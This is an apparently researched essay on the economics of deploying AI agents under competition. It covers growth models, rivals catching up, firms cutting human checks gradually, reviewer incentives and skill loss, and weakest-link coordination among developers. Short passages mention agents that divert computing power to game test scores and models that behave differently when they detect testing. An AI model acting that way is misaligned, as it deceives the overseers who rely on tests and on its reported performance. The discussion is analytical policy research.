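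Sytsma sets capital's share of output at 35% and matches initial technological growth to the observed rate of 0.9% a year. The values for agents are much more speculative. He assumes that one agent does the work of one to ten people in production and one to twenty in research. The computing power needed to run an agent varies by a factor of 1,000, and annual investment in computing equipment ranges from 0.3% to 10% of GDP. He runs the model 1,000 times up to 2045, using different combinations of values from these ranges.

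| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

The mean difference in annual GDP growth between Agent World and Tool World is 3.8 percentage points, and the median is 2.6. On average, Agent World's GDP is about 3.6 times Tool World's by 2045. If the growth difference were constant, the ratio after 20 years would be only about 2.1 at the mean difference and 1.65 at the median.

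The average ratio is so high because a few runs grow explosively. Suppose one run has no growth difference and another has a difference of 7.6 points. The average difference is 3.8 points, but the GDP ratios are 1 and about 4.2, for an average of 2.6. In some of Sytsma's runs, Agent World's GDP is several orders of magnitude larger, which raises the average much more. The median is a better guide to a typical run.

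Tool World grows faster than Agent World in about 2% of runs, by around 0.1 percentage points a year. In these runs, agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce. Across all runs, the computing power an agent needs has the largest effect on the size of Agent World's advantage. Agent World grows much faster in runs where agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, but only slightly faster where they make up less than a quarter. Productive agents that need little computing power would raise both their share of the workforce and the growth rate, so this pattern doesn't show that replacing the last human researchers causes a surge in growth.

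The model describes one economy at a time, with no trade, imitation or conflict between a country that uses agents and one that doesn't. Sytsma says it therefore can't show whether a restrained country would fall permanently behind or catch up by importing technology. The model thus leaves out one of the main forces that lower f in the recursion. It also assumes that agents can fully replace people. If they work best alongside people, the size of the human workforce would limit growth in Agent World too.

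Sytsma also assumes that agents are safe, so the growth difference reflects the economic loss from restraint but none of its benefits. He calculates that restraint would be worth the lost growth up to 2045 if its safety and other benefits were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP, depending on how risk-averse society is. He considers this threshold fairly low if agents could cause a catastrophe, although it would rise if growth continued to diverge after 2045.

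### How quickly rivals catch up

The size of a lead isn't enough to determine f, because a steady gap of 0.50 fits f = 0.9 with d = 0.05 as well as f = 0.5 with d = 0.25. The history of a lead is more informative, since leads that compound should be hard to overturn.

Small leads at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have become easy to overturn. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the index, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for as long. The closest was OpenAI's o1, which led for just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

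That median exaggerates the turnover between companies, because a company can replace its own leading model. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic had not held the lead for over a year. Still, OpenAI's early lead didn't compound quickly enough to keep competitors from overtaking it. These companies were all trying to advance as fast as they could, however. A developer that held back would also lose d in every period, so it might not recover as they did. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a larger lead in the models it uses internally.

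Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are one measure of how quickly the rest of the industry catches up. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of three months, or about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, it has found an average lag of four months and eight points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for some skills: six to seven months in cyber capabilities, as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

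The small increase from three months to four is little evidence that the leaders are pulling ahead permanently. However, the two averages cover different periods, and public benchmarks may understate the gap if developers tune their models to them. For a bookkeeping firm, the lag roughly limits how long a rival can benefit from exclusive access to a better model. Alder could get a model of similar quality within months, but if it kept its clerks, it would still give up the advantage of letting the software act alone.

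A constant lag in months also becomes a larger gap in capability if progress speeds up. In Burtsev's slowest run with AI feedback, AI takes about 53 years to go from his threshold for artificial general intelligence to his threshold for superintelligence, so a developer four months behind is only slightly less capable than the leader. In his fastest run, this takes less than six months, and a developer four months behind would reach the general intelligence threshold only about six weeks before the leader reached the superintelligence threshold.

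## How competition reduces human oversight by degrees

As AI progress speeds up, a lead of a few months matters more, and a firm can gain time by cutting human review. It can do this gradually. Alder could stop checking invoices under £50 this spring and those under £500 next year, while still employing clerks. The deployment game leaves out this possibility because it allows only an all-or-nothing choice. Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which racing teams can give up a little safety for a little speed, is closer to how a firm manages its staff.

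Most companies that use agents still check them often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. It is hard to tell from a system's accuracy how much checking it needs. In another test the paper cites, two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6% to reach the same reliability target.

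### Removing checks a few at a time

Suppose n identical firms each remove a fraction a of their human checks, starting with the least useful. (Here a is a fraction of checks, not the autonomy premium.) In this illustrative model, removing checks does three things:

- It multiplies a firm's odds of winning business from each rival by e^(da), where d measures how strongly customers reward the extra speed or lower price.
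- It multiplies the value of the whole market by e^(b × average a), perhaps because a cheaper service attracts new customers.
- It adds to the hazard of a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. The hazard is h/2n times the sum of all the firms' squared removals. It rises with the square because the first checks to go rarely catch anything, while the later ones matter more.

A firm's expected payoff is its share of the market, times the market's value, times the chance of avoiding disaster. If a firm removes slightly more checks than its rivals, its share grows at a proportional rate of d(n − 1)/n, since it already has 1/n of the market and can only win business from the rest. The market's value grows at a rate of b/n, and the hazard at ha/n. The firm stops removing checks when the gains equal the added hazard:

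d(n − 1)/n + b/n = ha/n, so a = (b + d(n − 1))/h.

If the result is above 1, the firm removes every check. If the firms decided together, none could gain share from the others, so they would stop at a = b/h. With b = d = 0.05 and h = 0.5, the results are:

| | Checks removed | Chance of disaster | Each firm's payoff, compared with keeping every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms decide together | 10% | 0.2% | 0.2% higher |
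| Two firms compete | 20% | 1% | The same |
| Five firms compete | 50% | 6% | 4% lower |
| Ten firms compete | 100% | 22% | 18% lower |

A d of 0.05 corresponds to an autonomy premium of about 5% in a Tullock contest with m = 1. With Alder's premium of 25%, d would be 0.22, and two firms would remove 55% of their checks instead of 20%.

When firms can cut oversight gradually, a threshold premium no longer protects restraint. If Alder and Birch had to keep all their checks or drop them all, then at d = 0.05 both would keep them, because dropping them would raise a firm's payoff by only about 5% before accounting for the danger, while adding a hazard of 0.125. When they can cut gradually, the first few checks they remove add almost no hazard, so even a tiny advantage justifies removing them.

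Each later cut also looks small to the firm making it. Suppose ten firms remove their checks a tenth at a time. The first cut raises a firm's payoff by about 0.5% and adds only 0.00025 to the hazard. The last cut brings the same gain and adds 0.00475, so it is still just worth making. But when all ten firms make it, their gains in market share cancel out, and the market becomes 0.5% more valuable while the hazard rises by 0.0475. The firms get little warning from experience, because with half of all checks gone they still have a 94% chance of avoiding disaster.

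A firm that restrains itself alone in this market loses little. If it removes only 10% of its checks while nine rivals remove all of theirs, its market share falls from 10% to 9.6% and its expected payoff falls by about 2%. The chance of disaster also falls, but only from 22% to 20%. A firm that cares only about its own payoff would not accept this trade.

### Layoffs and lost customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) finds a similar gap between what firms choose separately and what would be best for all of them, but the harm is lost consumer demand rather than lost oversight. In the model, AI does each task as well as a person, but displaced workers spend less, including on the products of the firms that replaced them.

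Each firm chooses what fraction of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the difference between the wage and the cost of AI, but integrating AI gets more expensive with each further task, at a rate k. Each automated task also reduces consumer spending in the sector by ℓ, which is the wage multiplied by the share of income that workers spend in the sector and by the share of lost income that new jobs or benefits don't replace. The n firms divide the sector's revenue equally, so the firm that automates the task bears only ℓ/n of the loss.

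The firm keeps automating until the saving no longer covers the integration cost and its own share of the lost demand. Firms that maximised their joint profit would count the whole loss:

- Each firm's choice: (saving − ℓ/n)/k
- The cooperative optimum: (saving − ℓ)/k
- The gap: ℓ(1 − 1/n)/k

These formulas apply when the results fall between no automation and full automation. The gap widens with competition because each firm bears a smaller share of the loss in demand it causes. Knowing this doesn't change a firm's best choice, which is the same whatever its rivals do.

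In the paper's numerical example, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income. The saving is then 70% of the wage, and ℓ is 35% of the wage. If k equals the wage, a monopolist automates 35% of its tasks, which is also the cooperative optimum. Two competing firms automate 52.5%, seven automate 65%, and very many automate 70%, twice the efficient rate. By the paper's formulas, seven competing firms earn only about a quarter of the extra profit they would earn by stopping at 35%.

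The factor of two depends on these values. If displaced workers recovered 60% of their income, very many competing firms would still automate 70% of tasks, but the optimum would rise to 50%. If new jobs paid more than the old ones, automation would create demand and competing firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely at present, because displaced workers have usually suffered lasting earnings losses. They also say AI has not yet displaced enough workers to test their prediction that profits will fall alongside mass layoffs.

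The oversight model assumes that all firms share both the benefits and the danger of removing checks, so competition does damage only through the fight for market share. This assumption may understate the damage, because wages saved by dismissing clerks go to the firm that dismisses them, at least until competition forces it to cut prices. If the whole benefit b went to the firm that removed the checks, two firms would remove 30% of their checks and five would remove 90%.

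In an extension of *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms also compete for market share. When AI produces more per task than a person, each firm automates further to take customers from its rivals. All the firms expand equally, so none gains share, but automation ends up further above the optimum. In the model, better AI therefore widens this gap, though it could still benefit consumers because the same spending would buy more goods.

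Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that, of the six policies they consider, only a tax on each automated task can close the gap. The right tax equals the loss that automating the task imposes on the firm's rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/n), or 30% of the wage with seven firms. A tax on profits doesn't work because it takes the same proportion whatever the firm automates, and a universal basic income raises demand without changing what a firm gains from automating one more task. Retraining and worker shareholding narrow the gap. Their model has one sector, one period and identical firms, and assumes that the government can observe how much each firm automates. They acknowledge that a tax in one country could push automation abroad. In the oversight model with ten firms, a similar charge would have to be 4.5% of a firm's expected payoff if it removed all its checks, and proportionally less if it removed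 fewer.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are also pessimistic about voluntary agreements. If four of the seven firms agree to maximise their joint profit, they automate 50% of their tasks. The other three stay at 65% rather than automating more in response, so the agreement helps everyone. But the outsiders gain more than the members, and a member would earn more by leaving. The researchers add that rivals can't verify each other's automation, and that punishing a cheat later can't reverse an investment already made. They argue this last point informally, since firms in the model choose only once. Their assumption that rivals can't verify automation also seems too strong for large layoffs, which companies often announce.

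### Paying people to look for rare errors

Firms may respond to more reliable AI by removing so many checks that the danger grows. In the oversight model, suppose better AI halves h, the danger from removing checks. Five competing firms then remove all their checks instead of half, and the chance of disaster rises from 6% to 12%. Further improvements make the market safer only after firms have removed every check.

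Firms may also struggle to get careful work from the reviewers they keep. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School find that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A firm may then rationally delay adopting the AI, let it work unsupervised and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

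Suppose checking a file properly costs Alder's clerk effort worth 10p and always catches an error, while a missed error costs Alder £200. Alder can't see whether the clerk is paying attention, so it pays a bonus for each file that turns out to be correct. A clerk who approves everything still earns the bonus whenever the AI is right. Checking raises the chance of a bonus only by the AI's error rate, so the bonus has to be 10p divided by that rate:

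| AI's error rate | Value of a check to Alder | Bonus needed for each correct file |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £20 | £1 |
| 1% | £2 | £10 |
| 0.1% | 20p | £100 |

Even in the last row, a check is worth twice the effort it takes, but Alder can't afford to motivate the clerk this way. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the required pay grows without limit under any scheme based only on accuracy. Their proof assumes that pay can't be negative. A £100 fine for a missed error would give the clerk the same incentive at little cost to Alder, but few clerks would accept such a contract.

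Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If Alder puts a known mistake into one file in 50 and pays the clerk £6 for each one caught, careful checking earns an average of 12p a file, which is enough to cover the effort, however rare real errors are. The clerk must be unable to tell planted errors from real ones, and Alder must remove any the clerk misses before the payment goes out. So better AI makes oversight unaffordable only if the firm relies on ordinary results to judge its reviewers.

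Reviewers may defer to AI even when their own judgement is better. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who accepts the AI's answer unless their own accuracy exceeds the AI's by more than the effort of working out the answer divided by their personal stake in being right. If a clerk values that effort at 50p and being right rather than wrong at £10, they will work out the answer only if they are more than five percentage points more accurate than the AI. This threshold is the same even if the client has thousands of pounds at stake.

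Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters fits this account. According to Collins in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a weaker system stayed more alert and improved their own skills. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites studies in which people checked more when checking took less effort or the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. It cautions that nearly all such evidence predates agents that work through long tasks.

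### How careful users give up

Declining attention can spread from one user to another. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes approaches that range from arguing with every AI answer to accepting answers by default. In between, people may develop ideas jointly with the AI, audit its answers before using them, or check only when the stakes are high.

Hila groups these approaches into responsible and delegative use, and treats the choice between them as a prisoner's dilemma. A person who delegates while others verify does best, since they work faster and still benefit from everyone else's reliable work. The next best outcome is that everyone verifies, followed by everyone delegating, and a person who verifies alone does worst. Careful users therefore fall behind and eventually start delegating too, which Hila calls "delegation lock-in". Errors then accumulate,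 people lose the ability to find them, and the quality of everyone's work declines. The lock-in could break down if products become so unreliable that buyers can't tell good ones from bad.

The paper describes two better outcomes. A minority who value understanding or accuracy for their own sake may keep verifying, especially if colleagues talk openly about how they use AI. Institutions can also require people to document sources and submit to audits, with penalties that make delegation less attractive. Hila assumes the order of payoffs and has no data on how people choose. A clerk who has to deal with her own mistakes would face different payoffs from a student who never hears about them.

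Oversight may also disappear more abruptly than in the model of gradual cuts. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who decide how much work to delegate to AI and how carefully to check it. Tiny differences in their ability to verify can lead to sharply different behavior. One of Alder's clerks might therefore check carefully while another, almost equally skilled at checking, approves everything.

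### Losing the skill to check

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can review them, and repeated requests for approval cause fatigue. Reviewers take shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Reviewers also get less practice at the work itself, so the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

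Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which experienced endoscopists became worse at detecting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, after routinely working with AI. It is less clear whether programmers or bookkeepers lose their skills at a similar rate. Mitchell and colleagues argue for better design, and much of their evidence concerns older automation or chatbots rather than agents.

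Skill loss can turn a reversible cut in oversight into a lasting one. Suppose one file in 100 contains a fraudulent invoice that would cost Alder £50, and checking a file costs 30p in wages. A clerk who catches 80% of the fraud saves an average of 40p a file, which is more than the check costs. If lack of practice reduces the catch rate to 40%, the check saves only 20p, and Alder has a reason to drop it. To bring it back, Alder would also have to retrain the clerk.

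Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important decisions and help users regain their understanding of what an agent is doing. They want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them work that preserves their skills. These measures take time, so a firm under pressure from faster rivals may delay them.

A firm may also keep its reviewers in name only. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person formally reviews decisions but lacks the time, evidence or authority to change them. Counting a firm's human reviews would then overstate its restraint. The paper recommends measuring whether reviewers catch near misses and can change outcomes. Such measurements also matter for competition, because customers have no reason to pay extra for real oversight if they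 can't tell it from the fictional kind.

### When checking pays

If customers can recognise good checking, a firm may gain business by keeping it, which would make d in the oversight model smaller or even negative. At d = 0, competing firms remove 10% of checks regardless of how many there are, the same as if they decided together. At d = −0.01, five firms remove only 2%, so competition preserves more oversight than the firms would choose jointly.

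Removing people may not always help a firm compete. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as AI makes tasks cheap to carry out, profits move to whoever can verify the results and take responsibility for them. An organisation may also do better to leave decisions with people, even when AI predicts more accurately, if having to decide leads them to gather valuable information. Some companies have brought back human staff after automating.

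Bauer describes how a firm could prove to customers that its people can still catch the AI's errors. Suppose the AI fails on one file in 100, and Alder's practised clerks catch 80% of the failures while Birch's catch 40%. A guarantee to pay £100 for every failure that reaches a client would cost Alder an average of 20p per file and Birch 60p. If clients pay 40p more for a guaranteed file, Alder profits from offering the guarantee and Birch doesn't. The guarantee therefore attracts clients who want real checking and gives Alder a reason to keep its clerks in practice.

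This works only if clients can prove that a failure occurred and Alder has enough money to pay. Insurance could allow Alder to make larger promises, but if the insurer charges both firms the same premium, the insured part of the guarantee costs Birch no more than it costs Alder, and clients can learn nothing about the firms' clerks from that part. Bauer finds that insurance lets clients use one guarantee to identify competent firms across a wider range of jobs only if the insurer audits the firms' skills. The paper's results are theoretical, and Bauer works for a compliance consultancy, which could benefit from such audits. New insurance policies cover AI failures, but since January 2026 there have also been exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance.

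Wages and profits can also limit how much harm unsupervised agents do. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models agents that divert some of their computing power from useful work to something else they value, such as scoring well on a test. When agents do less useful work, firms need fewer people to work alongside them, and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then earns more profit. Because the agents in the model also value profit, they divert less than they otherwise would. The effect weakens if diversion raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, which reduces profits but not the agents' test scores.

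In Pinter's model, extra verification doesn't always make people better off. When every firm verifies more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which brings back some of the diversion. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still help. This result depends on agents seeking profit. A bookkeeping agent that aimed only to pass its checks, for example, would not respond to wages.

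Like liability, customer choice works best against errors that harm an identifiable client. Alder's clients may pay for a clerk who catches a fraudulent invoice in their own accounts. They have much less reason to pay for a check that reduces the risk of a payment network collapsing, since Birch's clients would benefit just as much. Alder could therefore profit from keeping checks that protect its own clients while competition still pushed it to drop those that protect the whole network.

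## Restraint when many actors can deploy agents

Other firms' agents probably use the payment network too, not just Alder's and Birch's, so the effect of one firm's restraint depends on how all the firms' efforts combine. If twenty firms connect to the network and any one of them can bring it down, careful checking at nineteen may achieve little. Every careful firm helps, however, if the damage comes from thousands of small errors.

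### The sum, the weakest link and the best shot

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three rules for turning individual efforts into a shared benefit. The benefit depends on the total of all contributions under the sum rule, on the smallest contribution under the weakest-link rule, and on the largest under the best-shot rule. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) recounts Hirshleifer's example of the weakest link, a flat island called Anarchia that has no government. Each citizen builds a dike along one stretch of coast, and if the sea gets over the lowest dike, it floods everyone.

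Fraudulent invoices follow the sum rule. If twenty firms each pay ten fraudulent invoices a day, the total is 200, and a firm that catches eight of its own lowers the total by eight whatever the others do. The network is closer to Anarchia if one badly supervised agent could flood it with transfers. Defence can follow the best-shot rule. If one firm builds a monitor that stops runaway agents and the network installs it for everyone, the second-best monitor adds nothing. Restraint does little for this kind of defence, and a firm that gives up capable agents may be less able to build the monitor.

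The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, works out who supplies the effort under each rule. Suppose each firm gains 1 if the network keeps working, and the chance of failure is e^(−effort). A unit of effort costs Alder 0.05, Birch 0.2 and a third firm, Cedar, 0.4. Each firm would add effort until the chance of failure equals its own unit cost, because any more would cost it more than it gained. Varian's results then give these chances of failure, assuming the firms reach the best equilibrium available:

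| Rule | Alder and Birch | Alder, Birch and Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Sum or best shot | 5% (Alder does all the work) | 5% (Alder does all the work) |
| Weakest link | 20% (Birch sets the level) | 40% (Cedar sets the level) |

A newcomer with cheaper checks than Alder's would make the network safer under the sum rule, but under the weakest-link rule a newcomer can only reduce the network's safety or leave it unchanged.

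An advantage of the weakest-link rule is that nobody can leave the work to others. If Cedar drops its checks, it endangers its own profits along with everyone else's. Hirshleifer thought this helped to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their part. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* that free riding would be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this.

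The rule also affects what a firm achieves by committing early. Varian finds that under the sum rule, letting one firm choose first never makes the system safer and can make it less safe, because that firm may do nothing and leave the work to the other. Under the weakest-link rule, a firm that goes first can count on the other to match it, up to the level the other wants for itself. Alder's public promise to keep its clerks is therefore more likely to draw a similar promise from Birch if the weakest-link rule applies. This assumes that Birch would gain no customers by replacing its own clerks while Alder keeps its promise.

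### The most capable system and the least careful firm

People sometimes use "weakest link" for two different dangers, which require restraint from different firms. If only the leader's progress creates danger, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader is the weakest link even if it has the industry's best safety team. But if the danger depends on the firm that supervises its agents least, the weakest link may be a small firm with last year's model, in which case restraint by the leader does not reduce the danger.

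Many disasters probably require both a capable agent and lax supervision. Suppose an agent can bring down the payment network only if its capability is at least 60 on some scale and nobody is checking its actions. A leader at 100 leaves 10% of its agents' actions unchecked, a follower at 80 leaves 20% unchecked, and a small firm at 40 checks nothing. If all three run the same number of agents, the follower is the most dangerous. If the small firm's next model reaches 60, that firm becomes the most dangerous, even though no firm has changed how much it checks.

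Counting careless firms is therefore not very informative without knowing what their systems can do. For the same reason, a safe leading firm can't keep the industry safe for long through its own good conduct if the firms behind it keep improving.

### One abstention among twenty

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each firm that deploys agents has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster that hits everyone. With n deployers, the chance that at least one causes such a disaster is 1 − 0.98^n.

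| Firms deploying | Chance of disaster | If one abstains | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.96% | 2.00% | 1.96 |
| 20 | 33.2% | 31.9% | 1.36 |
| 200 | 98.24% | 98.21% | 0.04 |

One owner's abstention halves the risk of disaster when there are two deployers, but cuts it by only about 4% when there are twenty. In absolute terms, the reduction with twenty deployers is 1.4 percentage points, which is still about 70% as large as with two. If the disaster would cost the public £1 billion, an abstention is worth £19.6 million in the smaller group and £13.6 million in the larger one, so an owner who cares about the public has nearly as good a reason to hold back in either case. The argument that restraint is futile becomes strong only when disaster is close to certain anyway, as with 200 deployers.

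The selfish motive weakens much more. If the firms share a market worth £1 billion and the disaster would destroy it, abstaining saves Alder an expected £9.8 million when it has one rival, but only about £0.7 million when it has nineteen. The rest of the benefit goes to its rivals. But with more rivals Alder also gains less from deploying, because it has a smaller business to expand. In a Tullock contest with m = 1, if all its rivals have deployed, Alder does better to deploy too when its autonomy premium is above 4.1% with one rival, or 2.1% with nineteen. More rivals lower the threshold, as they do for a lone deployer, but the 2% danger was a weak deterrent even with one rival.

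If ten of the twenty firms abstain, the chance of disaster falls from 33.2% to 18.3%. Each further abstention reduces that chance slightly more than the one before, up to a full two percentage points for the last firm, so extending a pact becomes more worthwhile as it grows.

All of this depends on the risks being independent. If all twenty firms rent the same model, and a hidden flaw in it would cause the disaster as soon as any firm deployed it, the risk is 2% whether one firm deploys it or all twenty do. That is far lower than the total risk in the independent case, but one firm's abstention doesn't reduce it unless all the others abstain too.

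### Why large groups fall to the lowest effort

When a group of firms is only as safe as its least careful member, each firm's care is wasted unless all the others are careful too. This is a coordination problem, a stag hunt with many players and, usually, many possible levels of effort.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested a coordination game on students at Texas A&M University. In each round, every player chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number (Crawford 1991, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*). If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A player who chose 7 when somebody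 else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

There are seven equilibria, because whenever all the players choose the same number, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. Everyone prefers the equilibrium at 7. None of the seven large groups, which had 14 to 16 players, reached it. Their first choices varied widely, and after the third round the lowest number in each group was 1. But 12 of the 14 pairs who stayed together reached 7.

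Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected the results of several such experiments, recording the lowest number in each group in the fifth round:

| Players | Groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

In Varian's analysis, the number of identical firms does not affect a weakest-link system, but only because he assumes they find the best equilibrium. The experiments suggest this is unlikely in groups much larger than two. Even a third player makes it much less likely, which is discouraging for an industry with three or more leading developers.

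A player choosing between 7 and 1 should choose 7 only if there is at least an even chance that everyone else will. With one partner, being 50% sure of that person is enough. With 15 others who choose independently, the player has to be about 95.5% sure of each one. A group can therefore collapse because its players are slightly unsure of each other, even if none of them is greedy or confused.

Keeping the same partner mattered, as did the number of players. Crawford reports that when players changed partners every round, their choices drifted without a clear trend. Firms that face the same few rivals for years are more like the fixed pairs.

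Restraint is also easier in this game than in a real market, because undercutting the others wins no customers. A player who drops from 7 to 6 while the others stay at 7 loses 10 cents. If the drop also won customers worth more than 10 cents, all choosing 7 would no longer be an equilibrium, and even two players who trusted each other completely would start choosing lower numbers. The experiments show how restraint can fail even when nobody gains from breaking it, so they probably understate the difficulty for competing firms.

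### What restores coordination

Subsidizing human checks can make actors more careful while the subsidy lasts, but the effect might end with it. When Van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of choosing a high number, 96% of players in the large groups chose 7 by the fifth round. Within five rounds of the cost returning, 84% were choosing 1, even though the players had all seen that the group could manage 7.

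Weber had more success by starting with two players and adding others a few at a time until there were 12. When newcomers could see the group's record, several groups stayed above 1, and some coordinated on 7. Every group ended up at 1 if newcomers couldn't see the record or if all 12 players were there from the start. This favours starting a pact on AI agents with two or three developers and publishing its record before inviting more, rather than negotiating with the whole industry at once. But Riedl and colleagues note that only about a third of the groups that grew to 12 ever reached full efficiency, and they did so only occasionally.

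Riedl and colleagues got the best results by letting players choose whom to play with. Two players interacted only if both agreed, and each player's payoff depended on the lowest number among their own partners and on how many partners they had. Players who chose high numbers refused to interact with those who chose low ones, and the low choosers soon raised their numbers. Groups of 8 and even 24 reached the best equilibrium and stayed there, and their total earnings were 40 to 60% higher than those of groups that couldn't choose partners. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) similarly found that large, efficient groups usually formed when players could leave a group or merge with another.

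Banks could likewise refuse transfers from any firm whose agents act without checks. This would protect the network as long as excluded firms had no other way in. It wouldn't work against a danger that reaches people whether or not they deal with the firm responsible, such as an engineered disease or an attack on the power grid.

Communication is less reliable. Riedl and colleagues surveyed earlier experiments and found that talking and having a leader helped very small groups but gave mixed results in somewhat larger ones.

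Liability law can also steer firms towards a particular equilibrium. When safety depends on the weakest link, Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only firms that fall below it pay. He shows that making a firm pay for every failure isn't enough, because a firm that expects to be fully compensated for a failure has no reason to keep up its own checks and may become the weak link. A standard of care removes the reward for falling short and lets each firm know what to expect of the others.

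The problem is less severe if safety depends mostly, but not entirely, on the least careful firm. Cornes (2007) calls these "weaker-link" cases. They have only one equilibrium, so the firms don't have to guess which one their rivals expect, but that equilibrium may still involve too little effort for a safe outcome.

### The unilateralist's curse

A large group can also do harm when nobody is careless or selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents (people or organisations) that all want what is best for everyone, and that can each take an action that affects all the others. If each acts on its own judgement, the action happens more often than it should. A harmful action can happen if just one agent overestimates its value, and the more agents there are, the more likely it is that at least one will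 make this mistake.

Suppose five developers have each built an agent that would do more harm than good if released. Each tests its agent carefully, but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release would be beneficial. If these errors are independent, then even without competition or impatience, the chance that at least one developer releases its agent is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With twenty developers, it is 88%.

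*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, the winner's curse. The winner of an auction is whoever valued the item most, and so is likely to have paid too much. Similarly, a developer that is alone in wanting to release should suspect its own judgement. Suppose that beneficial and harmful releases are equally common, and that each developer independently judges correctly 90% of the time. If one of five developers thinks a release is beneficial and the other four disagree, the odds are 729 to 1 that the lone developer is wrong. The odds would be much less extreme if the other four had all relied on the same faulty test, or if they were holding back for commercial reasons.

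The paper's principle of conformity would discourage developers from acting alone. If at least three of the five developers had to agree before anyone released, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 41% to 0.9%. A majority would still approve a beneficial release 99.1% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would almost eliminate harmful releases but would also block 41% of beneficial ones.

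The critique *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support the principle of conformity. People who acted against prevailing opinion have sometimes done a great deal of good. The case for conformity is stronger when a mistake would be irreversible, because a delayed benefit can still arrive.

For AI, the size of the curse depends on how well developers can judge their own systems. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This raises each developer's chance of error. It may also lead all of them to make the same mistake, in which case requiring a majority to agree gives less protection than the calculation suggests. Sharing test results would help with errors caused by one developer's bad luck, but not with errors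 caused by a method they all use.

### Who can deploy capable agents

Few organisations can build the most advanced models, but far more people can use them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks, their plans for managing the risks of more capable models, in 2025. This is only a rough guide to how many companies can build such models, since a company can do so without publishing a plan. They also report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. When a chatbot company adds an agent to its product, it lets every subscriber deploy one.

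Closed models keep the number of independent decisions smaller than the number of users. If twenty bookkeeping firms rent their agents from one developer, that developer can require a person to approve large payments at all twenty, or cut off a firm that removes its checks, so the developer's restraint matters more than Alder's. But the developer's mistakes also affect all twenty firms at once.

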